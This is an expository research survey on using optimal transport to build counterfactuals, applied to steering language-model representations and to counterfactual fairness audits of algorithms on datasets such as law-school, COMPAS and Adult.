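The philosopher David Lewis held that "if A had been true, B would have been true" is correct when B is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. De Lara and colleagues, following Black and colleagues, connect optimal transport with this idea because transport pairs each case with a similar counterpart. Matching the whole distribution also keeps the counterparts realistic.

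One example uses body measurements of 247 men and 260 women. Changing only the recorded sex of a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg would produce a very unusual woman. The optimal transport map instead gives him a counterpart who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg.

This is a plausible answer, but it departs from Lewis's idea in two ways. Lewis compares possible worlds for one case at a time, whereas transport minimises an average over the population. Transport also measures distance only in the recorded features. In a structural causal model, the alternative world resembles ours because it has the same noise and, apart from the intervention, the same equations, but its features may be far from the observed ones.

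### When the optimal map recovers the counterfactual

De Lara and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree under certain conditions. Let $S$ be the concept, $X$ the features, and $f_s$ the function that produces $X$ from its noise $U$ when $S = s$. The theorem assumes a model without causal cycles and feature distributions with densities and finite second moments. It also needs three substantive conditions:

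1. No feature causes $S$, and the noise behind $S$ is independent of $U$.
2. Each $f_s$ is one-to-one, so the observation and its class determine the noise.
3. The counterfactual map $f_{s'} \circ f_s^{-1}$ is the gradient of a convex function.

The counterfactual map is then the optimal map for squared Euclidean distance.

By condition 2, an observed $x$ in class $s$ comes from exactly one noise value, $f_s^{-1}(x)$, so its counterfactual is $f_{s'}(f_s^{-1}(x))$. By condition 1, $U$ has the same distribution in both classes. Applying $f_s$ to $U$ gives the source distribution, and applying $f_{s'}$ gives the target distribution, so the counterfactual map carries the source distribution to the target. By condition 3, this map is also the gradient of a convex function. By Brenier's theorem, only the optimal transport map has both properties, so the counterfactual map is the optimal transport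 map.

Condition 1 gives a causal justification for premise 1, that the edited states should have the target distribution. Condition 3 takes the place of premises 2 and 3, but it concerns the unknown causal map, and we can't tell from the two distributions whether it holds. De Lara and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to identify the causal models that satisfy condition 3 when there is more than one feature.

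Linear additive models do satisfy it. In these models,

$$X = MX + wS + b + U,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes how the features affect each other. Solving for $X$ shows that the counterfactual map is a translation:

$$x \mapsto x + (I-M)^{-1}w\,(s'-s).$$

The translation includes indirect effects, such as a change in one feature that then alters another. Under condition 1, the translation equals the difference of means, so plain steering also recovers the counterfactual in the best-known case where optimal transport does. Fitting a more flexible map there would only add estimation error.

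De Lara and colleagues also give a nonlinear model in which changing $S$ stretches all features by the same positive factor and then shifts them. Plain steering fails in this model because it can't stretch them, but the optimal map and MiMiC are both correct.

### A concept that interacts with a feature

The theorem stops applying when the concept's effect on one feature depends on another. De Lara and colleagues give this counterexample:

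$$X_1 = U_1, \qquad X_2 = S X_1^2 + U_2,$$

with $S$ independent of the noise. The first two conditions hold. Changing $S$ from 0 to 1 sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, x_2 + x_1^2)$. The matrix of derivatives of this map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 2x_1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map's derivative matrix isn't symmetric unless $x_1 = 0$, so the map isn't the gradient of any function and can't be optimal. A different fixed weighting of the coordinates wouldn't help, because multiplying the derivative matrix by any symmetric matrix $M$ with positive eigenvalues still gives an asymmetric matrix when $x_1 \neq 0$.

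Replacing $X_1^2$ with $X_1$ makes the size of the error easy to calculate. If the two noise variables are independent and standard normal, the counterfactual map sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, x_2 + x_1)$. The table compares this map with three other edits.

| Edit | Destination of (1, 0) | Average squared displacement | Average squared distance from the true counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual map | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
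| Optimal map | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Knothe–Rosenblatt, second coordinate first | (0.71, 0) | 0.76 | 1.76 |

The optimal map moves the states about half as far as the counterfactual map, in squared distance. It does this partly by changing $X_1$, which the concept doesn't affect. It still comes closer to the counterfactual than plain steering, which changes nothing here because the means are equal. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map that starts with the first coordinate is exactly the counterfactual map, but the one that starts with the second leaves the states further from the counterfactual than no edit would. Matching the distribution can therefore bring an edit closer to the counterfactual or take it further away, depending on which map a researcher chooses.

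### The law-school data

De Lara and colleagues compared a causal matching with a transport matching on data from 163 US law schools and more than 20,000 students. The features were the entrance-exam score and the grade average before law school, and the question was what a Black student's values would have been if the student had been white. For the causal matching, they used a model by Russell and colleagues in which race adds a constant to each feature:

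$$X_1 = b_1 + w_1 S + U_1, \qquad X_2 = b_2 + w_2 S + U_2.$$

The counterfactual therefore adds the same vector $w$ to every Black student's values. De Lara and colleagues built the transport matching by computing an optimal coupling between 800 students from each group and extending it to other students.

The two matchings looked similar but had different errors. The translation gave some students a grade average above 4.0, the highest possible. The transport matching kept its counterparts within the range of the data but matched some unusual students poorly, probably because there were few similar students to learn from.

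The similarity is weak evidence that either matching is right. If two clouds differ mainly by a shift, the optimal map will be close to a translation, whatever caused the difference. The true counterfactual might also change some students' ranks, which neither matching would reveal. The impossible grades show that the linear model can't be exactly right. The transport map avoids such grades by construction, so its realistic output doesn't show that its individual pairings are correct.

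### What the 2025 results rule out

De Lara and Ganassali study causal models without cycles, assuming that each feature's noise can be recovered from the feature and its causes, and that the features have densities after an intervention. They show that the optimal maps between all values of the concept are the counterfactual maps if and only if each counterfactual map applies a separate non-decreasing function to each coordinate.

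This follows from their result on when the optimal and Knothe–Rosenblatt maps agree. If the causal graph has no cycles, each feature depends only on earlier ones, so the counterfactual map is triangular when the features are in causal order. An optimal map that is also triangular must transform each coordinate separately. The concept may therefore shift or stretch each feature, but its effect on one feature can't depend on another feature.

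When a concept has three or more values, the optimal maps may not fit any structural causal model of this kind, even one with cycles. Counterfactual maps always satisfy

$$C_{a''\leftarrow a'} \circ C_{a'\leftarrow a} = g_{a''}\circ g_{a'}^{-1}\circ g_{a'}\circ g_a^{-1} = C_{a''\leftarrow a},$$

so a detour through a third value can't change the result. The optimal maps between plain, formal and humorous texts in the earlier example failed this test. Each could be a counterfactual map on its own, but no single model of this kind implies all three.

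A further difficulty is that the coordinates of a hidden state needn't correspond to causal variables. Suppose a hidden state is a linear mixture $h = Rx$ of causal features $x$, with $R$ invertible. If $R$ is a rotation, it preserves distances, and the optimal map still has the same effect on the causal features. If $R$ stretches some directions more than others, a counterfactual that treats each feature separately can stop being optimal. A translation remains a translation under any such mixture, so plain steering keeps its causal interpretation, but more flexible optimal maps may not.

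### Three alternatives to least movement

**Following a causal graph.** De Lara and Ganassali show that Knothe–Rosenblatt maps always correspond to some acyclic causal model, provided the distributions have densities and the concept has at most countably many values. Machado and colleagues propose sequential maps that take the order of the features from a causal graph. These maps give the correct counterfactual if the graph is right and raising a feature's noise always raises the feature. The wrong order can cause considerable error, as the table above shows. Even with the right order, the counterfactual can be wrong if changing the concept reverses the effect of the noise.

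**Choosing the matching explicitly.** De Lara proposes canonical representations, which separate what an experiment can test from what it can't. In the earlier dose example, a randomised trial determines the distribution of health at each dose. The analyst then chooses how one person's outcomes at different doses depend on each other, without changing those distributions.

De Lara adds a third model to the two described earlier, in which patients keep or reverse their ranks. It treats a person's outcomes at different doses as random, with a correlation of about 0.61 between doses of 4 and 6. If Alice has a health score of 5 at the lower dose, her score at the higher dose would be 6.9 with ranks kept and 12.6 with ranks reversed. Under the third model, it would average 8.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Optimal transport would keep the ranks, but the trial provides no evidence for preferring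 that model. De Lara notes that the statistician Philip Dawid called such untestable claims "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to avoid them.

An intervention sets a variable by overriding its normal causes, which Liu and colleagues connect with the local "small miracle" in Lewis's work. They study backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every equation and change the noise. In one of their examples, a shared signal has stopped two production lines. If someone intervenes to force the first line to run, the second remains stopped. In the backtracking counterfactual, the first line is running because there was no stop signal, so the second is running too.

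Their method starts with the noise values compatible with the observation and moves them as little as possible to values that produce the required event. They call this objective "a modeling choice". The result also depends on the choice of units. Suppose $A = U_1 + U_2$, both noise variables are 0, and the event requires $A = 1$. The nearest solution sets both to 0.5. If we measure the second cause in units ten times as large, the equation becomes $A = U_1 + 10V$, and 99% of the change in $A$ now comes from the second cause. De Lara and Ganassali prove, however, that such a change of units leaves an ordinary counterfactual map unchanged. The backtracking method also requires the full causal model, so it can't replace transport when researchers use transport because they don't know that model.

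### Counterfactuals from rewritten texts

For language models, researchers can often approach the counterfactual directly by rewriting a text so that only the concept differs, running the model on it, and recording the hidden state. Each text determines its hidden state, so researchers don't have to guess the noise, but they still have to determine which rewritten text is the right one.

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) points out that changing the grammatical gender of one noun may leave the rest of the sentence ungrammatical, so it produces the counterfactual with an algorithm that works through the sentence's grammatical structure. Other concepts are harder to isolate. *CausaLM* (2020) gives the example of rewriting a clinical note in a different writing style, and uses this difficulty as a reason to edit the model's representation rather than the text.

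"Only the concept differs" can also describe two kinds of edit. Suppose a biography describes a male lawyer. One rewrite changes only his name and pronouns. Another also changes whatever else would have been different if he had been born a woman, which may include his specialism. Researchers have to choose between these meanings before they can say whether an edit was right.

Whether the recovery theorem applies also depends on how the data arose. Toxic and non-toxic comments from the internet probably violate condition 1, because the topic of a discussion can influence whether people become abusive. Apple's paired image prompts come closer to satisfying it, because the researchers chose the style themselves. With those pairs, one could compare each transported state with the state the styled prompt actually produces.

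### Decoding edited states into text

In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) turned edited representations back into text to see what the edits had changed. They encoded each short biography as a single vector with a text-embedding model, edited the gender information, and trained a second model to reconstruct text from the vectors. They made the edits with LEACE, MiMiC and MiMiC+, a stronger version of MiMiC that pushes the vectors further along the difference of means.

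MiMiC's edits usually changed the gender as intended. After it moved women's biographies towards men's, human readers judged 82% of them to be about men, compared with 3% of the originals. In the other direction, the share judged to be about women rose from 10% to 86%. LEACE is supposed to remove gender instead of reversing it, but readers judged 66% of the women's biographies to be about men after erasure and found only 8% unclear. A text decoder may have to output a gendered pronoun even when the vector doesn't favour either gender.

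Other content changed along with gender. In biographies of doctors, MiMiC often replaced "Dr." with "Ms". "Developer" became more common when women's biographies became men's, while "maternal" and "domestic" became more common in the opposite direction. In one example, MiMiC+ changed a male lawyer who handled a variety of issues into a woman who practised family law, including child custody.

These are errors if the aim was to change only the name and pronouns. Some of them might be right if the aim was to include the social consequences of gender, but we can't tell which from the biographies. Transport reproduces the association between gender and specialism in the data whether or not gender causes it. A dataset with fewer female doctors than male ones doesn't show that this particular doctor would have lost the title.

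Some changes may also come from the decoder, which altered numbers and places even when nobody had edited the vector. Reconstruction also lowered accuracy in a separate experiment on reducing gender bias, where classifiers that predicted a person's profession scored 86.4% after training on the original biographies and 81.5% after training on unedited reconstructions. To account for the decoder's changes, Avitan and colleagues compared word frequencies in the edited texts with those in unedited reconstructions. This helps separate the effects of the edit from those of the decoder on average, but not reliably for a single biography.

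### Keeping the randomness of generation fixed

A counterfactual for generated text also has to account for the random choice of each token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats this randomness as the noise in a structural causal model. The sampler adds an independent random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Because the numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the model's usual probabilities. Running the edited model with the same random numbers produces the counterfactual text.

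The random numbers used to generate an existing text are usually unknown. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore draw them from the values that would have produced that text, so one text can have several counterfactuals. Condition 2 of the recovery theorem fails here because the observed tokens don't determine the random numbers.

The token probabilities don't determine the counterfactual either. Suppose a model assigns 50% to "Paris", 25% to "Rome" and 25% to "Milan", and an edit changes these to 25%, 50% and 25%. The original model wrote "Milan". The table shows what the edited model would have written under three samplers with identical probabilities. The last two draw one number between 0 and 1 and use it to pick from a list in which each token has a share equal to its probability.

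| Sampler | Counterfactual when the original token was "Milan" |
|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | "Milan" 80%, "Rome" 20% |
| List in the order Paris, Rome, Milan | Always "Milan" |
| List in the order Paris, Milan, Rome | Always "Rome" |

If a program records its sampler and random seed, this question has a definite answer. Otherwise, answering it requires an assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel version by its simplicity and its long use in models of human choice.

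They used it to test several edits of GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, including MiMiC for gender and a steering vector for honesty. The original model continued the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences, and their method then generated the counterfactual continuations. Few of these sentences concerned the edited property, so an edit without side effects should have left most of the continuations almost unchanged.

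MEMIT, which changes a stored fact by adjusting the model's weights, made the most precise edits, but its median edit distance was still about 10 to 15% of the text's length. The steering methods changed the text more. These distances exaggerate the initial effect of an edit, because one different token can lead the model to write a different sentence. But users see the resulting text, so the distances measure a side effect that matters to them.

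Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at 75 texts about the Louvre after using MEMIT to change the museum's location in the model from Paris to Rome. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome. One original text said that Bernard le Gendre established it in Paris in 1308, but its counterfactual credited Pope Hadrian in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes as evidence that the edit isn't minimal. But if the Louvre had been in Rome, a different founder would be plausible. As with the lawyer's specialism, whether such a change counts against the edit depends on whether the counterfactual should include the consequences of the move.

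### Measuring the distance to a true pair

Avitan and colleagues' and Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments compare the text before and after an edit. A more direct test would compare the edited hidden state with the state of a text that a person had rewritten. Let $h$ be the original state and $h^+$ the state of the rewritten text. The error of an edit $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\|f(h)-h^+\|^2.$$

If plain steering adds the average difference between paired states, its error is the total variance of $h^+ - h$. This error is zero if rewriting moves every state by the same vector. A transport map comes closer to the counterfactual than plain steering only if it has a lower error on new pairs.

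No edit can reach zero if editors rewrite the same text differently. If two editors work independently in the same way, and their texts have states $h^+$ and $h^{++}$, the error of any fixed edit is at least

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|h^+-h^{++}\|^2.$$

Measuring this limit would show how much of the error a better map could remove. Even if the error were low, the model's output would still need checking, because a small difference in hidden states can have a large effect on the text.

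Paired texts can also help to design the edit. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes collecting the differences between paired states and finding the few directions that account for most of their variation. A steering map may then change the state only along those directions. For a matrix $V$ whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, one version is

$$h \mapsto h + V B V^\top (h-m),$$

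where $m$ is a reference mean and $B$ determines the change. Everything perpendicular to the chosen directions stays exactly the same at that layer, although later layers may mix it with the edited part.

Sood would first check whether such directions exist. Each half of the pairs should yield similar directions, and movement along them should track the concept but not the length, topic or sentiment of the text. If the checks fail, the researcher should not claim to have isolated the concept. This method uses the pairs to determine what may change, which transport between unpaired clouds can't do. Transport could still set how far each state moves along the chosen directions. With a single direction, it would preserve the states' order, which is correct if changing the concept never reverses their ranks.

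## The record in counterfactual fairness

Anyone who audits a hiring algorithm for discrimination wants to know whether it would have treated a woman differently if she had been a man. Nobody can produce her male counterpart the way an editor can produce a text's counterpart by rewriting it. Researchers were using optimal transport to answer the auditor's question by 2020, several years before the first transport-based steering methods.

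### Parity and counterfactual fairness

Let $S$ be a protected attribute such as sex or race, $X$ a person's other features, and $h(X,S)$ an algorithm's decision. The algorithm satisfies statistical parity if its decision is independent of $S$. For a yes-or-no decision, this means it accepts the same share of every group. An employer who interviews the best 30% of men and a random 30% of women satisfies parity.

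In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a criterion for individuals, called counterfactual fairness. It requires that a person's decision would have had the same distribution if their protected attribute had been different:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(h(X_{S=s},s)\mid X=x,S=s\big)=\mathcal{L}\big(h(X_{S=s'},s')\mid X=x,S=s\big).$$

Here $X_{S=s'}$ stands for the features the person would have had with the other value of the attribute, according to a structural causal model. De Lara and colleagues show that this condition is the same as requiring $h(x,s)=h(x',s')$ for almost every pair of a person and their causal counterpart.

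If the features don't influence the attribute and their noise is independent of it, counterfactual fairness implies parity. The converse fails, as De Lara and colleagues show with a one-feature model. Let $U$ be uniform between 0 and 1, with $X=U$ in one group and $X=1-U$ in the other. An algorithm that accepts everyone with $X$ above 1/2 doesn't use the attribute and accepts half of each group. But a person with the value $x$ would have had $1-x$ in the other group, so switching groups would reverse every decision.

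Applying Kusner's definition requires the causal model, which is rarely known. Experts would have to agree on the causal graph, the equations and the noise distribution for every dataset. Learning the graph from data is computationally hard and still leaves the equations unknown. Researchers therefore often assume a form for the equations, usually linear, and fit them by regression.

### FlipTest

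FlipTest, which Emily Black, Samuel Yeom and Matt Fredrikson published in 2020, uses an optimal transport map instead of a causal model to pair people in one group with counterparts in the other. It then checks whether the algorithm's decision differs within each pair.

Transport can work better than changing one entry in a record. Suppose an employer accepts only people taller than 180 cm. If an auditor changes only the recorded sex of the man from the previous section, who is 190 cm and 80 kg, he still passes and the rule looks neutral. His transported counterpart is a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg, who fails. De Lara and colleagues say that changing the entry alone typically hides bias for this reason. They also find that matching the percentiles of height and weight separately produces women unlike those in the data.

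A flip doesn't prove discrimination, because the job may require height. Similarly, in research on surgery during childbirth in the United States, if Black mothers have fewer operations because their babies tend to be smaller, the difference isn't discrimination in itself. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues call such a feature a resolving variable. Someone has to decide which features count as resolving, and a transport map that changes all of them doesn't reflect that decision.

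FlipTest can find problems that parity misses. Let $a$ be the share of women whom the algorithm rejects but whose male counterparts it accepts, and $b$ the share for whom the reverse is true. If the map reproduces the men's distribution exactly, then

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{man})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{woman})=a-b.$$

With $a=b=20\%$, parity holds although 40% of the decisions flip.

According to De Lara and colleagues, Black and her coauthors found that their transported counterparts were nearly identical to those from causal models. This is weak support if those causal models were linear, because the recovery theorem then predicts the agreement.

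### How a choice of coupling can hide unfairness

De Lara and colleagues generalise the idea from optimal maps to any coupling $\pi$ of the two groups. An algorithm is fair with respect to $\pi$ if

$$h(x,s)=h(x',s')\quad\text{for }\pi\text{-almost every pair }(x,x').$$

They prove that this implies statistical parity, whichever coupling is used. The pairs include everyone in both groups with the correct weights, so if both members of every pair get the same decision, the groups must have the same acceptance rate.

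A second result is that any classifier that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair under some coupling. An auditor can build such a coupling by randomly pairing accepted people in one group with accepted people in the other, and rejected people with rejected people. This works because parity means both groups have the same acceptance rate. De Lara and colleagues warn that a company could use this for "unethical fair-washing".

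Suppose two women and two men apply for a job, and a test score is the only relevant feature.

| Applicant | Test score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | Rejected |
| Bea | 5 | Accepted |
| Carl | 9 | Accepted |
| Dan | 5 | Rejected |

The employer accepts the stronger man and the weaker woman, so each group has an acceptance rate of 50%. Optimal transport on the scores pairs Ana with Carl and Bea with Dan. The scores within each pair are equal, but the employer accepts one person and rejects the other. If the employer instead pairs Ana with Dan and Bea with Carl, the average squared displacement rises from 0 to 16, but both people in each pair get the same decision, so the employer passes.

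Requiring the minimum-cost coupling rules out this trick only if everyone agrees on the distance. Suppose the records also contain commuting distance, which is 10 km for Ana and Dan and 30 km for Bea and Carl. Measured in kilometres, pairing by score has a cost of 400 and the pairing that favours the employer still has a cost of 16, so optimal transport selects the latter. Measured in tens of kilometres, pairing by score has a cost of 4, so optimal transport selects it and the employer fails. The employer could also claim to have chosen people by commute rather than by sex, and no one could refute that from these four records.

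When parity fails, an auditor can still pair as many equal decisions as possible, which reduces the share of flips to the difference in acceptance rates but no further. A low flip rate therefore means little without an independent reason for the coupling. De Lara and colleagues say that practitioners must be able to justify their choice of coupling unless legal experts impose one.

### Training a predictor with transported pairs

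De Lara and colleagues also used transported pairs to train fairer predictors. For two groups, their training objective has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(h(X,S),Y\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\big|h(x,s)-h(x',s')\big|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for a wrong prediction, $\pi$ is the optimal coupling for squared Euclidean distance, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of fairness. They tested it on four datasets:

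| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Features | Training / test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Women, men | 35 | 32,724 / 16,118 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Black, white | 6 | 4,120 / 2,030 |
| Law | First-year grade | Black, white | 2 | 13,109 / 6,458 |
| Crimes | Violent crime rate of a community | At least half Black, other | 97 | 1,335 / 659 |

The experiments used logistic regression for the first two datasets and linear regression for the others, with values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 10 and ten random splits of the data. A classifier counted as treating a person fairly if at least 90% of the weight of that person's counterparts received the same decision.

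As $\lambda$ rose, counterfactual fairness improved, parity tended to improve, and accuracy fell. An earlier method by Zafar and colleagues, which aims directly at group fairness, lost less accuracy at the same level of parity, but the transport method did better on counterfactual fairness. This advantage is partly built in, because De Lara and colleagues measured counterfactual fairness with the same kind of optimal coupling they had used in training. However, they computed a new coupling for the test data, so the gain wasn't limited to the pairs seen in training.

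On the law-school data, transported pairs can be compared with pairs from a causal model. Training with transported pairs reduced the unfairness measured with causal pairs almost exactly as much as training with the causal pairs did, and the predictions still varied between people. But that causal model only shifts each group, so the theorem implies this result too.

This case also makes group and individual fairness hard to tell apart. If counterparts differ by the same vector $w$ for everyone, a linear predictor with weights $\theta$ and a group term $c$ gives every pair the same gap, $\theta^\top w+c$, so removing the average gap removes every individual gap. On these data, the method of Zafar and colleagues behaved like a counterfactually fair predictor. De Lara and colleagues suggest the likely cause is the simple model and small number of features.

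### Following a causal graph

Plain transport treats all features alike, even if one causes another. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) instead moves the features one at a time, in the order given by a causal graph. For the law-school data, the paper assumes that grades before law school influence the entrance-exam score. The method first replaces a Black student's grade average with the one at the same percentile among white students. It then finds the student's exam percentile among Black students with the same original grades, and assigns the score at that percentile among white students with the new grades.

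This is a Knothe–Rosenblatt map, except that each feature depends only on its direct causes in the graph instead of on all earlier features. Like that map, it needs only one-dimensional matchings, and an auditor can follow each step.

A transported counterpart's score can depend on the causal graph. In one simulated example, a person with features $(-2,-1)$ has a score of 18.2%. Changing only the group raises the score to 37.8% by the paper's formula. The transported counterpart scores 61.4% if the first feature causes the second and 56.3% if the second causes the first. Plain transport gives 56.5%, close to the result for the second graph.

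Fernandes Machado and colleagues then compared average results on real data. They trained a logistic regression, gave everyone in the protected group a counterpart, and averaged the change in predicted score. The protected groups were Black students, women and non-white defendants. The comparison included fairadapt, an earlier method that also follows a causal graph but uses quantile regression.

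| Data and prediction | Change the attribute only | Plain transport | Fairadapt | Sequential transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: above-median first-year grade | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37–0.39 |
| Adult: high income | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The first row gives a range because the paper reports two slightly different values. When the researchers removed race from the law-school model's inputs, the gap was still 0.18 to 0.20 with all three kinds of counterpart. Changing only the race entry gives a gap of zero for this model, because race is no longer one of its inputs.

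The close agreement on the law-school data looks like support for all three methods, but it says little about who is paired with whom. If $m$ is the predicted score and a map $T$ reproduces the other group's distribution exactly, the average change is

$$\mathbb{E}[m(1,T(X))-m(0,X)\mid S=0]=\mathbb{E}[m(1,X)\mid S=1]-\mathbb{E}[m(0,X)\mid S=0].$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $T$, so even random pairing would give the same average, and all exact maps must agree on it. The three methods disagree on Adult and COMPAS, so at least two of them didn't exactly match the other group's distribution on each dataset. On COMPAS, the choice of method changes the sign of the gap.

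### When the graph is wrong

Fernandes Machado and colleagues tested wrong graphs on 500 simulated people whose two features were independent within each group. Adding a false arrow between the features, in either direction, hardly changed the counterparts. One person's score should have risen from 62.2% to about 92.4%. Sequential transport with the correct graph gave 92.5%, and plain transport gave 90.4%.

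This is a mild test, because if two features are independent in both groups, conditioning one on the other makes no difference apart from estimation error. Reversing an arrow between dependent features is more serious, as in the example with scores of 61.4% and 56.3%.

Omitting a necessary arrow can make the map fail to reproduce the target distribution. In the earlier Gaussian example with a target correlation of 0.6, a graph without an arrow between the features would lead the program to change nothing. An auditor can detect this error by comparing the transported group with the real one. The same comparison may not reveal a reversed arrow, because both orders can reproduce the target exactly.

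### Splitting a gap into direct and indirect parts

Mediation analysis asks how much of a difference between groups passes through intermediate features. Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, apply sequential transport to this question. Let $\mu_s(x)$ be the average outcome for people in group $s$ with features $x$, and let $x^*$ be the transported features of someone in group 0. The method splits the total difference into

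$$\underbrace{\mu_0(x^*)-\mu_0(x)}_{\text{indirect}}+\underbrace{\mu_1(x^*)-\mu_0(x^*)}_{\text{direct}}.$$

The indirect part changes only the features, and the direct part changes only the group. In the COMPAS data, group 0 is non-white defendants, and the outcome is whether a person reoffended within two years. Negative numbers mean less reoffending after the change.

| Method | Indirect | Direct | Total |
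|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transport | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Entropic transport | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sequential transport | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Fairadapt | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Plain and sequential transport both attribute most of the difference to features such as age, prior offences and the degree of the charge. With an exact map and accurate outcome models, the total is the difference between the two groups' reoffending rates, so it shouldn't depend on the method. Entropic transport's total of zero is therefore a warning sign, and blur from regularisation is a likely cause.

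The split between direct and indirect parts depends on the map whenever the outcome model is nonlinear. If the model is linear, every exact map gives the same indirect part, because that part depends only on the average of the transported features.

*Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* describes each counterpart as differing "minimally" from the original person in transport cost. Each one-dimensional step is minimal given the steps before it, but the whole move need not be, and in the Gaussian example its transport cost was about twice that of the optimal map. A better reason for the longer move is that it follows the causal graph, if the graph is right. The paper acknowledges that a wrong graph may distort the transports.

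### Repairing scores at the least cost

Paula Gordaliza, Evgenii Chzhen and their colleagues use transport to impose parity between groups rather than to estimate what would have happened to each person. They move the groups to a common distribution called a barycentre, which has the smallest average squared transport distance to the groups, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model predicts the scores 20, 40 and 60 for three people in group A, and 40, 60 and 100 for three in group B. The barycentre averages the two groups' scores at each rank, so both groups receive 30, 50 and 80. The average squared change is 200. Raising group A's scores to match group B's would also achieve parity, but with an average squared change of 400.

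For predicted scores, the case for minimality is unusually strong. Let $f$ be the original prediction and $g$ a prediction that satisfies parity. Under parity, $g$ has the same distribution $\nu$ in every group, so

$$\mathbb{E}(f-g)^2\;\ge\;\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(f_s,\nu),$$

where $p_s$ is the size of group $s$ as a share of the population and $f_s$ is the distribution of its original scores. The barycentre is the $\nu$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. If the original scores have no ties, sorting reaches this minimum with a fixed rule. If $f$ is also the true average outcome given the features and the group, then

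$$\mathbb{E}(Y-g)^2=\mathbb{E}(Y-f)^2+\mathbb{E}(f-g)^2.$$

The squared displacement is then exactly the accuracy lost, measured by squared error.

All four premises are easier to defend for repairing scores than for steering. The goal is a distributional condition, so premise 1 follows. How far a score moves measures a real loss in the units of the prediction, which supports premises 2 and 3. A map between single scores needs far less data than a map between vectors of 4,096 coordinates, which helps with premise 4. The argument is weaker when the analyst repairs features instead of scores, because the analyst must again decide how a change in one feature compares with a change in another.

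The repair changes the scores as little as parity allows, but that doesn't make parity the right goal. The repair preserves everyone's rank within their group, so if the model ranks the women inaccurately among themselves, that ranking stays the same. The program must also know each person's group to choose the correction, and people with the same original score can receive different corrections. In the example, a score of 60 becomes 80 in group A and 50 in group B.

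### A convention or a causal claim?

Critics of transported counterparts can point to the example in which, according to the causal model, every decision would have been reversed. The two groups there have identical distributions, so the optimal map leaves everyone's features unchanged and a transport audit finds no reversals. The observed data fit both answers equally well. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* accordingly presents its COMPAS results only as a way of dividing up the differences between the groups, not as causal effects of race.

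De Lara and colleagues reply that the causal approach has the same weakness, because nobody can check whether a fitted causal model is the true one. A transport map requires no assumptions about how the data arose. Its counterparts also resemble real people in the other group, while some of those produced by the linear model of the law-school data do not. They also argue that attributes such as race and sex rarely have observed causes, so the groups' observed distributions are usually the right targets.

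This last argument is weaker when the data cover only a selected group of people. Everyone in the COMPAS data had been arrested. If the police arrest Black people for less serious conduct, race and conduct are related among those arrested, even if they are unrelated in the population. The distribution of white defendants is then the wrong target for a Black defendant's counterpart, even if the matching between the two groups is improved.

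De Lara and Ganassali acknowledge that counterfactual claims can't be tested without further assumptions, but note that definitions of fairness, harm and credit rely on such claims. They want researchers to state which matching they chose. An explicit rule lets another auditor repeat the calculation, check that the counterparts match the real group, and see whether different units change the result. These checks can't show that a particular woman would have become the man she was paired with.

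An explicit rule protects against fair-washing only if the company can't choose it after seeing the decisions. A regulator could fix the features, their units and the transport cost in advance, and require the company to report the flip rate under a few other reasonable choices as well. If the rate stays high under all of them, the case for investigating the algorithm doesn't depend on one disputed matching. A low rate is weaker evidence of fairness, because nobody may have tried the matching that pairs people with their true counterparts.
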